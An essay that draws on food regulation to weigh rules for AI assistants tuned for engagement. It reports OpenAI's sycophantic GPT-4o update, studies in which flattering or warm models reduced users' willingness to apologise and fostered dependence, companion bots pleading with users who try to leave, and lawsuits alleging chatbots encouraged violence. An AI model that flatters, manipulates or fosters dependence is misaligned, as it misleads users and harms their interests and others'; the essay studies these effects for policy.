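# What food regulation teaches about governing AI assistants built to keep people engaged

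## Food environments and assistants built for engagement

A person's food environment is the supply, price, labelling, promotion and placement of the food they choose from. It includes the recipe for a loaf of bread, the size of a soft drink, the sweets beside the till and the cartoon on a cereal box. Governments that wanted healthier diets used to leave most of this alone and advise people through dietary guidelines, school lessons and poster campaigns. Over the past few decades, many have started to regulate food products and the places that sell them. Legislators now face a similar choice over conversational AI, because some assistants flatter their users or become hard to give up, and their makers can profit from this.

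### From advising the eater to changing the product

Advice costs little and leaves the choice with the person, but the person has to act on it again at every meal, against a great deal of persuasion to do otherwise. The Consumer Federation of America's *Food Industry Excess Offers a Warning on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people may fully intend to cut added sugar and eat their vegetables, but companies earn more from ultra-processed food (roughly, industrial products that nobody could make in a home kitchen, though researchers dispute the boundary). The federation cites an estimate that such food accounts for over half of the $2.9 trillion that listed food companies have paid to shareholders since 1962, and puts food marketing to American children at about $2 billion. The federation is an advocacy group and does not test advice against other measures, but the incentive it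 describes is real, and advice does not change it.

Changing a product works without relying on people's willpower. If a baker cuts the salt in a loaf by a tenth, everyone who eats that loaf gets less salt from it, including people who have never read a guideline. This kind of recipe change is called reformulation. Here the word also covers changes a company makes to an assistant's training or behaviour in response to a rule. Economists see a further reason to intervene, even when eaters harm nobody else, because people harm their future selves in ways they don't fully weigh when they choose. Economists call this harm an internality. For example, someone enjoying a soft drink now may give too little weight to the risk of diabetes in twenty years.

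Regulators have five main instruments. A label puts a warning, a score or a colour on the packet. A levy taxes the product, often at a rate that rises with its sugar content. A ban removes an ingredient, and a limit caps its amount. Promotion and placement rules restrict advertising, discounts and where shops can display a product, for example at the checkout. A voluntary target is a level of salt, sugar or calories that companies agree to aim for, usually with no penalty if they miss it.

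Most of these measures need a threshold, the measured level at which a product becomes subject to the label, levy or ban. Thresholds encourage bunching, the clustering of products just on the favourable side of the threshold after a government announces a rule. The effect of a levy depends heavily on pass-through, the share of the tax that reaches the buyer as a higher price. Because a national rule usually applies to everyone from the same day, researchers often have no unaffected group for comparison. They instead use an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after the rule with a projection of the trend before it.

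### How training on feedback produces flattery

An engagement-optimized assistant is a conversational AI that its developer trains or tunes on signals of use or approval, such as return visits, session length or user ratings. The harms most often linked to such products are sycophancy and emotional dependence, and both can arise without anyone at the company intending them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests support. Emotional dependence is reliance on an assistant that the user finds hard to reduce and that continues when it no longer brings much benefit.

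The developer starts with a language model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. People then compare or rate the fine-tuned model's replies. Paying people to judge every reply in a long training run would be too expensive, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies raters would prefer. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Finally, product teams test the new version on a small share of users and keep it if those users like it better or use it more.

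These steps can amplify raters' mild preference for flattery. Suppose raters prefer the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55 times in 100. Under the formula, the flattering reply scores only about 0.2 higher, but an assistant trained purely to maximize the score would choose it every time. Real systems don't reach this extreme because developers penalize drift from the original model and add other signals, for accuracy or safety. How much these systems flatter depends on how the developer weights the signals. The live test can favor flattery further, because a version that brings people back more often looks better, whatever their reason for returning.

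### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, whose *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, went wrong. OpenAI's training combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The resulting model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

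Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

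OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

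This is OpenAI's own description of its mistake, written within days, and the company calls the diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the thumbs data contributed, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone was trying to lengthen sessions. But the sycophantic model passed review because the people who tried it liked it, which is awkward for a regulator. A taste panel has the same limitation, since it can show that people prefer a sweeter biscuit without showing whether it is good for them.

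### What subscriptions and advertising reward

A subscription brings in the same fee whether the customer sends ten messages a month or a thousand, and every message uses computing power that the company pays for. The company gains when customers stay subscribed, so it has reason to make the product hard to leave, but longer sessions earn it nothing directly. With advertising, longer sessions can earn money directly, because each further conversation is another chance to show an ad.

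OpenAI now relies on both subscriptions and advertising. Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI* relays an insider's remark to the Financial Times that, before the ads arrived, about 70% of OpenAI's revenue came from the roughly 5% of users who paid. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by late August 2026, less than 200 days after the ads launched, annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion and was helping to fund a free tier for a service with more than a billion weekly users. In most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a sale, so a short conversation with someone choosing a laptop is worth more than an evening of small talk. OpenAI therefore has less incentive to maximize the time people spend than it would if advertisers paid for every view.

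OpenAI has also promised that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", a principle quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. eMarketer's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* observes that the advertising plan only works if engagement stays high. Both can be true, because a developer can exclude time spent from its training signals and still train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The April episode shows that training on those ratings is enough to cause trouble.

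Some of the pressure comes from users. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how people protested and expressed a sense of loss when OpenAI toned down GPT-4o's displays of emotion and attachment. The company then restored the features while strengthening its safeguards. The companion app Replika faced a similar reaction when it tried to curb overdependence.

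### How many people use AI for company

Fraser and colleagues describe companion chatbots as conversational agents designed for sustained social interaction, usually with a persistent persona. Examples include Replika, Nomi and Character.AI. These chatbots express affection, remember personal details and sometimes send messages first. People also increasingly use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini for companionship, and several of the most serious reported incidents involved ChatGPT. State laws define "companion chatbot" differently, but broadly the term means conversational AI that can sustain a personal or emotional relationship.

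Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the figure for emotional support at one in five among adults under 30. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) finds a higher overall rate, with 27% of adult internet users in the US having significant emotional or social interactions with AI. A third of those, or about 9% of the total, regard the AI as a friend. The Elon figure includes people who confide in a chatbot or rehearse difficult situations with it, many of whom would probably not tell a pollster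 that they use it "for companionship". To estimate how many people a rule will reach, legislators have to decide which of these groups it is for.

Young people use AI for companionship more than older people do. In a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Those who used it as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots or chatbots affect their social lives. A single survey cannot settle that question; it would take experiments.

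### The comparison with food

Some users compare chatbots to food themselves. In Data & Society's *Social Snacks*, an essay drawn from interviews about chatbots and mental health, Trevor jokes that twenty dollars a month is a good price for a "diet girlfriend", the partner he created in ChatGPT. Another user, Ariel, thinks ChatGPT can be manufactured like junk food, to make people want it more. The essay argues that companions comfort people for a while without nourishing them, and that companies can tune conversation for craving as the food industry tuned snacks. Some companion bots produce guilt-laden pleas when a user tries to leave. These comparisons are metaphors from interviews and don't measure anything. The essay's remedy also differs from product regulation. Because many users would be isolated without the chatbot, it asks for affordable mental health care, working hours that leave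 time for friends, and public places to meet them. Food policy faces a similar problem in neighbourhoods with no fresh food to buy, where removing snacks would not give people anything better to eat.

An essay by the Consumer Federation of America draws a different lesson. It argues that governments' deference to the food industry led to a public health crisis, and that they should not defer to technology companies in the same way. Most of the essay is about food sellers' use of AI, such as the pricing software with which the delivery service Instacart charged some customers up to 23% more for identical products.

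Ashley Gearhardt, Kelly Brownell and Allan Brandt published a paper on cigarettes and ultra-processed food in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2026, and discussed it on the Duke University podcast The Leading Voices in Food, in the episode *Food engineering is fueling preventable disease* (2026). They argue that cigarette makers adjusted the dose of nicotine so that smokers felt stimulated but never quite satisfied, and treated the tobacco so that nicotine reached the body faster. Gearhardt sees a parallel in the enzymes that food manufacturers use to break down starch before anyone eats it. Their account of engineered craving doesn't cover chatbots, so anyone who wants to extend it to AI assistants has to identify what plays the role of the dose. Two candidates are the amount of praise per reply and the number of unprompted messages per day.

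Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) compares companions to drugs and medical devices rather than to food. It notes that drugs take about nine years to reach the American market and devices about seven, and concludes that the law could keep minors off companions altogether. The choice of analogy matters because drugs and food are regulated with different tools. A new snack, unlike a new drug, needs no clinical trial, and food regulators mostly work on products already in wide use, as general assistants now are.

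Food regulation fits AI assistants badly in four ways. First, a laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit and expect the next packet to match, but an assistant's replies vary from one run to the next, and OpenAI altered GPT-4o's behaviour overnight by editing its instructions. Any threshold would have to rest on a test across many conversations, and the result could be out of date within a day. The same flexibility makes reformulation quick, and OpenAI replaced the model for all its users in about 24 hours. Second, an assistant adapts to each user. OpenAI saw cases in which memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect, so a test on a new account may miss the people with the most at stake. Third, a levy on soft drinks works partly by raising the price people pay, but messages to a free assistant cost the user nothing, so a levy could act only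 through the company. Fourth, an assistant produces speech, so a limit on what it may tell an adult invites a free-speech challenge in American courts that a limit on an ingredient does not.

### State law in late 2026

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependency. Several forbid chatbots from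 posing as mental health professionals. The laws differ considerably in which chatbots they cover. California's appears to cover ChatGPT, but Fraser and colleagues find it unclear whether New York's does. Lawmakers have paid much less attention to flattery than to dependence, and Washington's is the only enacted law that *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) marks as addressing sycophancy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that New York has since banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, effective January 1, 2027. Congress could still override all of these laws through pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rule, and President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI.

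## Deciding which harm a rule should correct

Some people buy sugary drinks without knowing how much sugar they contain. Others know and plan to cut down, but keep buying them. A legislator who chooses a policy before finding out which problem is common may solve the wrong one. A bigger sugar label does nothing for someone who has read the old one and still can't stop. Similarly, a notice that a chatbot is a machine does little for a user who already knew that.

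### Four reasons to intervene

People sometimes choose a product because they are wrong about it. A shopper picks a granola bar as the healthy option without realizing that it has as much sugar as the chocolate bar beside it. A label is the obvious remedy, since it supplies the missing fact and leaves the choice to the shopper. With an assistant, people may be wrong about how impartial its opinions are. Someone describes a quarrel with a sister, asks who was right, and takes the reply as a neutral view, when the model tends to side with the user. A label could correct that belief if people still remembered the label while the model was agreeing with them.

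Weak self-control is a different problem, because the person already has the facts. They open a family bag of crisps for a handful and finish the bag, although that morning they would have chosen a smaller one. Economists call this kind of harm to one's later self an internality. A levy makes the price reflect some of that harm, and economists have a formula for how large the levy should be. Limits and defaults, such as a smaller standard portion, work without changing the price. Similarly, a user may mean to stop talking to an assistant at eleven and still be talking at one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares designing for the wish of the moment with giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Messages to a free assistant have no price for a levy to raise, so the practical instruments are limits that users set in advance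 and defaults such as switching off unprompted messages.

A sale can satisfy both buyer and seller and still harm someone else. Where public insurance covers diabetes treatment, taxpayers bear part of the cost of other people's soft drinks, and a levy can recover some of it. The alleged harms to third parties from assistants are rarer and much worse. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, cites a lawsuit that blames OpenAI for helping someone plan a school shooting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) describes claims that Character.AI's products encouraged teenagers towards violence against their own families. Courts would have to establish what happened in each case. Liability suits this kind of harm better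 than a levy does, because a court can examine a particular conversation and injury, whereas a levy charges every user a small amount based on the average harm.

Finally, competition can make a better product unprofitable. Suppose one soup maker cuts its salt by a fifth. Customers used to saltier soup switch to a rival, even though their taste would have adjusted if every brand had made the cut together. A product standard binds every maker at once, so none loses customers by going first. Developers of AI assistants face the same problem with praise. A version that flatters less may score worse with users in a live test, as the GPT-4o episode suggests, and a company that makes its assistant less warm when its rivals don't may face protests like those against OpenAI and Replika.

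This last reason depends on the others, because if buyers could recognize the better product and keep choosing it, the company that made it would win. A company loses customers by offering low-salt soup or a candid assistant only where buyers misjudge what they are getting or give too much weight to first impressions. The case for a standard is therefore partly practical, because changing a few dozen products may be easier than correcting the beliefs and habits of hundreds of millions of people. It still requires evidence that those beliefs or habits are faulty, and for assistants that evidence is recent.

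### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a food trial, because the researchers controlled the dose. They trained a "steering vector" for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The vector is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. A model steered this way jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user. The researchers made five versions of the model by scaling the vector with a multiplier, λ, from −1 (colder and more formal) to +1 (warmer).

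More than 2,000 adults, chosen to match the UK census, each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates) and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. A separate group of about 1,500 had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones slowly more so. They never found the warm versions more helpful. But participants with warm versions became more attached, reporting about 6 points more sadness than the others when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster over the month.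 They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though their sense that the model understood them declined.

Psychologists who study addiction separate "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed over the month, measuring wanting by sadness at the end of conversations. Both had risen for 45% of participants and fallen for 18%. Another 14% liked the assistant more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

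Using a warm version instead of a cold one led to about 4 more people with this profile per 100 users (one in 23). Having emotional conversations instead of policy debates had the same effect. Combining a warm model with emotional conversation, as companion apps do, led to about 9 more per 100 (one in 11).

These numbers need careful handling in a legislative hearing. The profile is a pattern in a month of questionnaires, not a clinical diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something without depending on it. When the researchers offered everyone extra time to say goodbye to the model, 44% took it, but on average people with warm versions were no more likely to do so than people with cold ones. The one-in-23 result narrowly passed a one-sided statistical test (p = 0.025), though the evidence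 for the one-in-11 result was stronger. The researchers also compared warm models with ones they had deliberately made cold, so replacing a warm assistant with an ordinary one would probably change less.

Attachment peaked at a moderate dose, about λ = 0.5, and fell at the maximum, where the model's warmth seemed to put people off. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of 0.28 on the same scale, and models had been getting warmer each year, so ordinary assistants were moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

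Users felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this effect faded over the weeks. After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between users of the warm and cold versions. Participants who had discussed emotional matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the policy debates had helped people and the emotional conversations had no effect, but the researchers did not randomize people between those two groups. The results therefore fit part of the definition of emotional dependence, continued wanting without much benefit, but they don't show that four weeks with a warm assistant harmed the average adult.

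Its most useful result for a regulator may be that people overrate warmth in brief, isolated exchanges. Developers usually train assistants on ratings of such exchanges, so a company that follows those ratings faithfully will build something its customers like less a month later.

### Flattery and the missing apology

Warmth and sycophancy overlap but aren't the same. A model can be chatty and still tell a user that they behaved badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied agreement directly, first measuring how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. On requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was to blame.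 They chose only posts where the voters had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

They then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In the more realistic one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Half used a model set up to affirm them, and half used one set up not to. Those with the flattering model ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise mend things, a drop of 10%. In the other experiment, participants read replies to an invented dispute, and the effects of flattery were larger, at about two points and one and a half points. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

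People preferred the model that had this effect on them. In both experiments they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Age, personality and attitudes to AI made little difference, so a rule that covered only vulnerable users would miss most of the effect.

The study bears on three of the reasons. Users mistook flattery for good advice, the person who never gets an apology is a third party, and a developer who reads the ratings learns to build an assistant that flatters. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions minutes after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether users later acted on them. A half-point difference on a scale of willingness falls far short of showing that a family was damaged.

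### A month with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial of extended chatbot use, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

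Journalists and campaigners often cite the finding that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the long conversations. Most people stayed close to the minimum, and the average was 5.3 minutes a day. Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but everyone had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether the chatbot or the time of year was responsible.

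The factors that the researchers did randomize give a legislator little guidance. For the same amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice reported less dependence than people using text, the opposite of what one would expect from a more engaging product. But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and an analysis that holds time constant leaves out any harm from the extra minutes. Personal topics slightly lowered dependence compared with a free choice of topic, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional talk raised reliance compared with policy debates. The two trials used different comparisons and questions, so they don't strictly conflict, but they don't provide enough basis for a rule about permitted topics.

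A later analysis of the same participants, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer effect. It compared whom people said they would turn to with a personal issue before and after the month. Among those with personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (participants could pick both). Among those with impersonal topics, both shares hardly changed.

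In separate laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues let people choose between an AI and a human stranger as a listener, then assigned them one at random. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The AI seemed better than the human only to people who had originally chosen it, but talking to it made people more likely to choose AI next time, whichever listener they had originally chosen.

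*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, a companion policy paper by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), interprets these shifts as the early part of a slide away from other people. The paper notes that many users never seek comfort from a machine. Someone asks for help wording an apology, mentions feeling guilty, and receives a kind reply. On this view, users can't have weighed the risk, because they didn't know they were starting anything.

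The same data also fit a more cheerful explanation, that people tried something and found it better than they had expected. In the laboratory, those who had wanted a human thought more highly of the AI's support after five minutes with it, while those who got the human stranger they had asked for felt less supported than they had expected. If people are simply learning what a product is good for, the shift corrects a mistaken belief and a regulator has nothing to fix. A change in preference becomes worrying when people keep choosing something that they enjoy less or wish they used less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether enjoyment faded, but none of these studies tested whether people wanted to cut down.

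### What food and social media researchers measured

Food researchers have firmer evidence because they can weigh people. *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Kevin Hall and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which 20 adults lived in a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order. The researchers matched the meals for the calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre on offer, and let people eat as much as they liked. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the minimally processed diet. They did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant.

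That last detail resembles the chatbot finding. People consumed more of something without enjoying it more, so how much they consumed was a poor guide to how much it benefited them. The food trial was tiny and short, but the researchers measured intake instead of asking about it, and the excess showed up within two weeks as weight gain, which has no equivalent in the chatbot trials.

Later trials confirmed the direction of the effect but complicated the explanation. Hamano and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with nine overweight men in Japan, who ate about 800 more calories a day during a week of ultra-processed food. Dicken and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial in England, in which 55 adults ate at home and spent eight weeks on each diet, with both diets following national healthy-eating guidelines. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1%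 on the ultra-processed one. Processing still made a difference, but improving the ultra-processed diet removed the weight gain. Regulators who treat "companion chatbots" as a single category should expect similar differences within it, because a model's behavior may matter more than its category.

None of the food trials shows why people overeat. People may lack self-control, or they may eat fast and notice too late that they are full. The best source for a method that isolates self-control is *Digital Addiction* (2022), a study of social media by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They gave some of their roughly 2,000 American smartphone users an app for capping their own future use of social media and similar apps. People who had the app cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Someone who already uses these apps as much as they plan to has no reason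 to set a cap, so the reduction suggests a lack of self-control. The researchers paid another group to use their phones less for three weeks, and that group kept using them less after the payments stopped, which indicates habit. Using both results in an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

Both sides can use this figure. People would rather avoid nearly a third of their use, but an outright ban would also take away the more than two-thirds that they want on reflection. A developer of AI assistants could easily run the same kind of experiment by letting a random group of users set tomorrow's limit today and counting how many do. Until someone publishes such an experiment, a legislator who cites weak self-control as the reason for a chatbot rule is relying partly on evidence about Instagram.

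### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that most of this research leaves out what users would have done otherwise, which determines whether there is any harm. The humans in the sycophancy study were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, but most people with a grievance take it to a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them more than any chatbot. In one of the experiments, the researchers had told the "non-sycophantic" model to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and few people have a confidant who does that.

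The choice of comparison can change whether a chatbot appears to help or harm people, as well as the size of the effect. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. In another trial, four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for treating mental illness, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment can make people feel worse. The law also depends on a comparison. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken, and Tappin could find no guidance on what "otherwise" means.

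Knox and colleagues partly answer this by counting a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Which comparison matters depends on the rule. A legislator who wants to keep people off companions needs to know what they would do instead, and Tappin is right that hardly anyone has measured this. For a product standard, the legislator needs to compare two versions of the assistant, as the warmth and sycophancy experiments did. Tappin's objection still applies to the size of the effects. No sensible standard would require a model to be cold or to condemn its user, so the benefit of moving from today's assistants to somewhat franker ones is presumably smaller than the differences found in those experiments.

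Ambrose, writing for ITIF, raises a different objection, that "addiction" is not a scientifically accurate word for chatbot use. Ambrose argues that every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another, and that no research links them to harm on the scale of lung cancer. That is fair, and the four-week trials don't justify using the word. But the objection doesn't settle much about regulation, because governments tax soft drinks without first establishing that sugar is addictive, and an internality exists wherever people regularly act against their own plans.

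The ITIF report also treats sycophancy as a scapegoat, because users prefer flattering models and nobody can define flattery precisely enough to ban it. Flattery is hard to define, but the argument from preference is weaker, because the dispute is about whether a preference people express in the first few minutes should count.

The ITIF report is strongest on what people would lose under a clumsy rule. Many people who confide in a chatbot have no therapist nearby, can't afford one, or are awake when none of their friends are. According to Ambrose, shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. The trials give averages, and the average effect on wellbeing can be zero even if the assistant helped some people and hurt others.

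Even the word "dependence" can mean different things. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four called themselves dependent, but they mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales of AI dependence, such as one about being unable to bear the loss of access. They explained their dependence in terms of using the chatbot constantly, saving time, and handing over their homework and decisions. Only five of them used it for company. They differed from other users in how often they turned to it, typically several times a day instead of several times a week, but not in how long their sessions lasted.

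This may be a failure of the scales, which psychologists adapted largely from work on addiction and which may overlook a new kind of reliance. Or people may be using a strong word for a convenience, as they might say they depend on a calculator. Either explanation weakens the case for a rule based on a questionnaire score or on hours in a single session. California's law requires break reminders for minors every three hours, so a minor who opens the app twenty times a day for two minutes at a time would never see one.

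### How well the evidence supports each reason

The evidence best supports correcting company incentives, particularly for flattery. Two experiments found that people reward the flattering model, a month-long trial found that early ratings overstate the lasting appeal of warmth, and OpenAI has described how a similar signal helped make one of its releases worse. This evidence is moderately strong because different methods led to similar conclusions, but no one has measured how many customers a company loses when its assistant flatters less. It favours a product standard that tests an assistant's behaviour over weeks of use, because the problem is hardest to see in a single session.

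The evidence for weak self-control is suggestive. An extra 4 to 9 people in 100 wanting an assistant more while liking it less would amount to 40 to 90 million people on a service with a billion users, but it is not known whether the pattern holds outside the trial or persists. The evidence is enough to justify cheap and reversible measures, such as limits that users can set for themselves, but not to set the rate of a levy, which would require an estimate of the cost that users neglect.

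Users do form mistaken beliefs. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues mistook flattery for quality, and they felt that warm models knew them better, even when those models had no memory of earlier chats. After a month with a warm model, they were also slightly more likely to believe that AI is conscious. A label may not correct these impressions, because the product renews them in every conversation.

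Harm to others has the weakest evidence of an average effect but the most serious individual cases. A modest drop in people's willingness to apologize doesn't justify a tax. The allegations of violence, if courts uphold them, would justify liability in those cases but would not be evidence about typical use.

One gap affects all four. The participants in these trials were adults, with an average age of about 40 in the OpenAI and MIT study, while most of the state laws reserve their strictest protections for minors. Children may well be more susceptible, but ethics boards are unlikely to approve a trial that randomly assigns them to spend a month with a chatbot built to keep them engaged. Legislators who protect children first are making a reasonable bet, but they are extrapolating from evidence about adults.

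## Warning labels and disclosure

All twelve state companion-chatbot laws include a disclosure rule. Notices appeal to legislators because they cost companies little and leave users free to ignore them. Food labels appeal for the same reasons, but their results have been mixed. Sugar purchases fell sharply after Chile required warning labels on packaged food, while researchers found no clear change in what people bought after England required calorie counts on menus. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether a label told people something new and whether a company could remove it by changing the product.

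### Chile's black octagons

Chile's Congress approved a food labelling and advertising law in 2012, and the details became final in June 2015. Since June 2016, manufacturers have had to print a black octagon on the front of a packaged product for each limit it exceeds, labelling it "high in" sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. The law exempts foods with no added sugar, sodium or saturated fat, so plain oats carry no octagon although they exceed the calorie limit. Schools may not sell labelled products, and companies may not market them to children under 14.

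The limits tightened in 2018 and again in 2019. In the second phase, the sugar limit for solid food fell from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 15, and the sodium limit fell from 800 milligrams to 500. The sugar limit for drinks fell less, from 6 grams per 100 millilitres to 5. The government announced all three sets of limits at the outset, so companies could plan for the strictest ones. The second phase also banned daytime television advertising for labelled products.

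*Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) followed the grocery purchases of 2,844 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019. The study compared what the households bought during the second phase with a projection of the trend from the three years before the law. "High-in" products here are those over the final, strictest limits, whether or not they carried an octagonal warning label at the time.

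| Change in purchases, second phase | From "high-in" products | From all products |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | −36.8% | −20.2% |
| Sodium | −21.9% | −13.8% |
| Saturated fat | −15.7% | −9.6% |
| Calories | −23.0% | −8.3% |

The right-hand column matters more for health than the left-hand one, which campaigners for labels will want to quote. Each person bought about 52 fewer calories a day from high-in products and 15 more from everything else, a net fall of 36. The left-hand column also combines changes in what people buy with changes in recipes. When a company cuts the sugar in a drink to below the limit, the drink leaves the high-in group even if the same people keep buying it.

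Nearly all the fall in sugar came from drinks. Sugar from drinks fell by 30%, while sugar from food fell by about 3%, a drop that could be due to chance. Taillie and colleagues suggest that someone who gives up a sugary drink can have water instead, and that manufacturers can replace sugar with sweeteners more easily in a drink than in a biscuit. Richer and poorer households cut their calories by similar amounts. Tightening the limits did not clearly reduce calories further than the first phase, when the net fall had been 40 calories a day. Purchases of "high-in" products kept dropping, but people bought more of other things.

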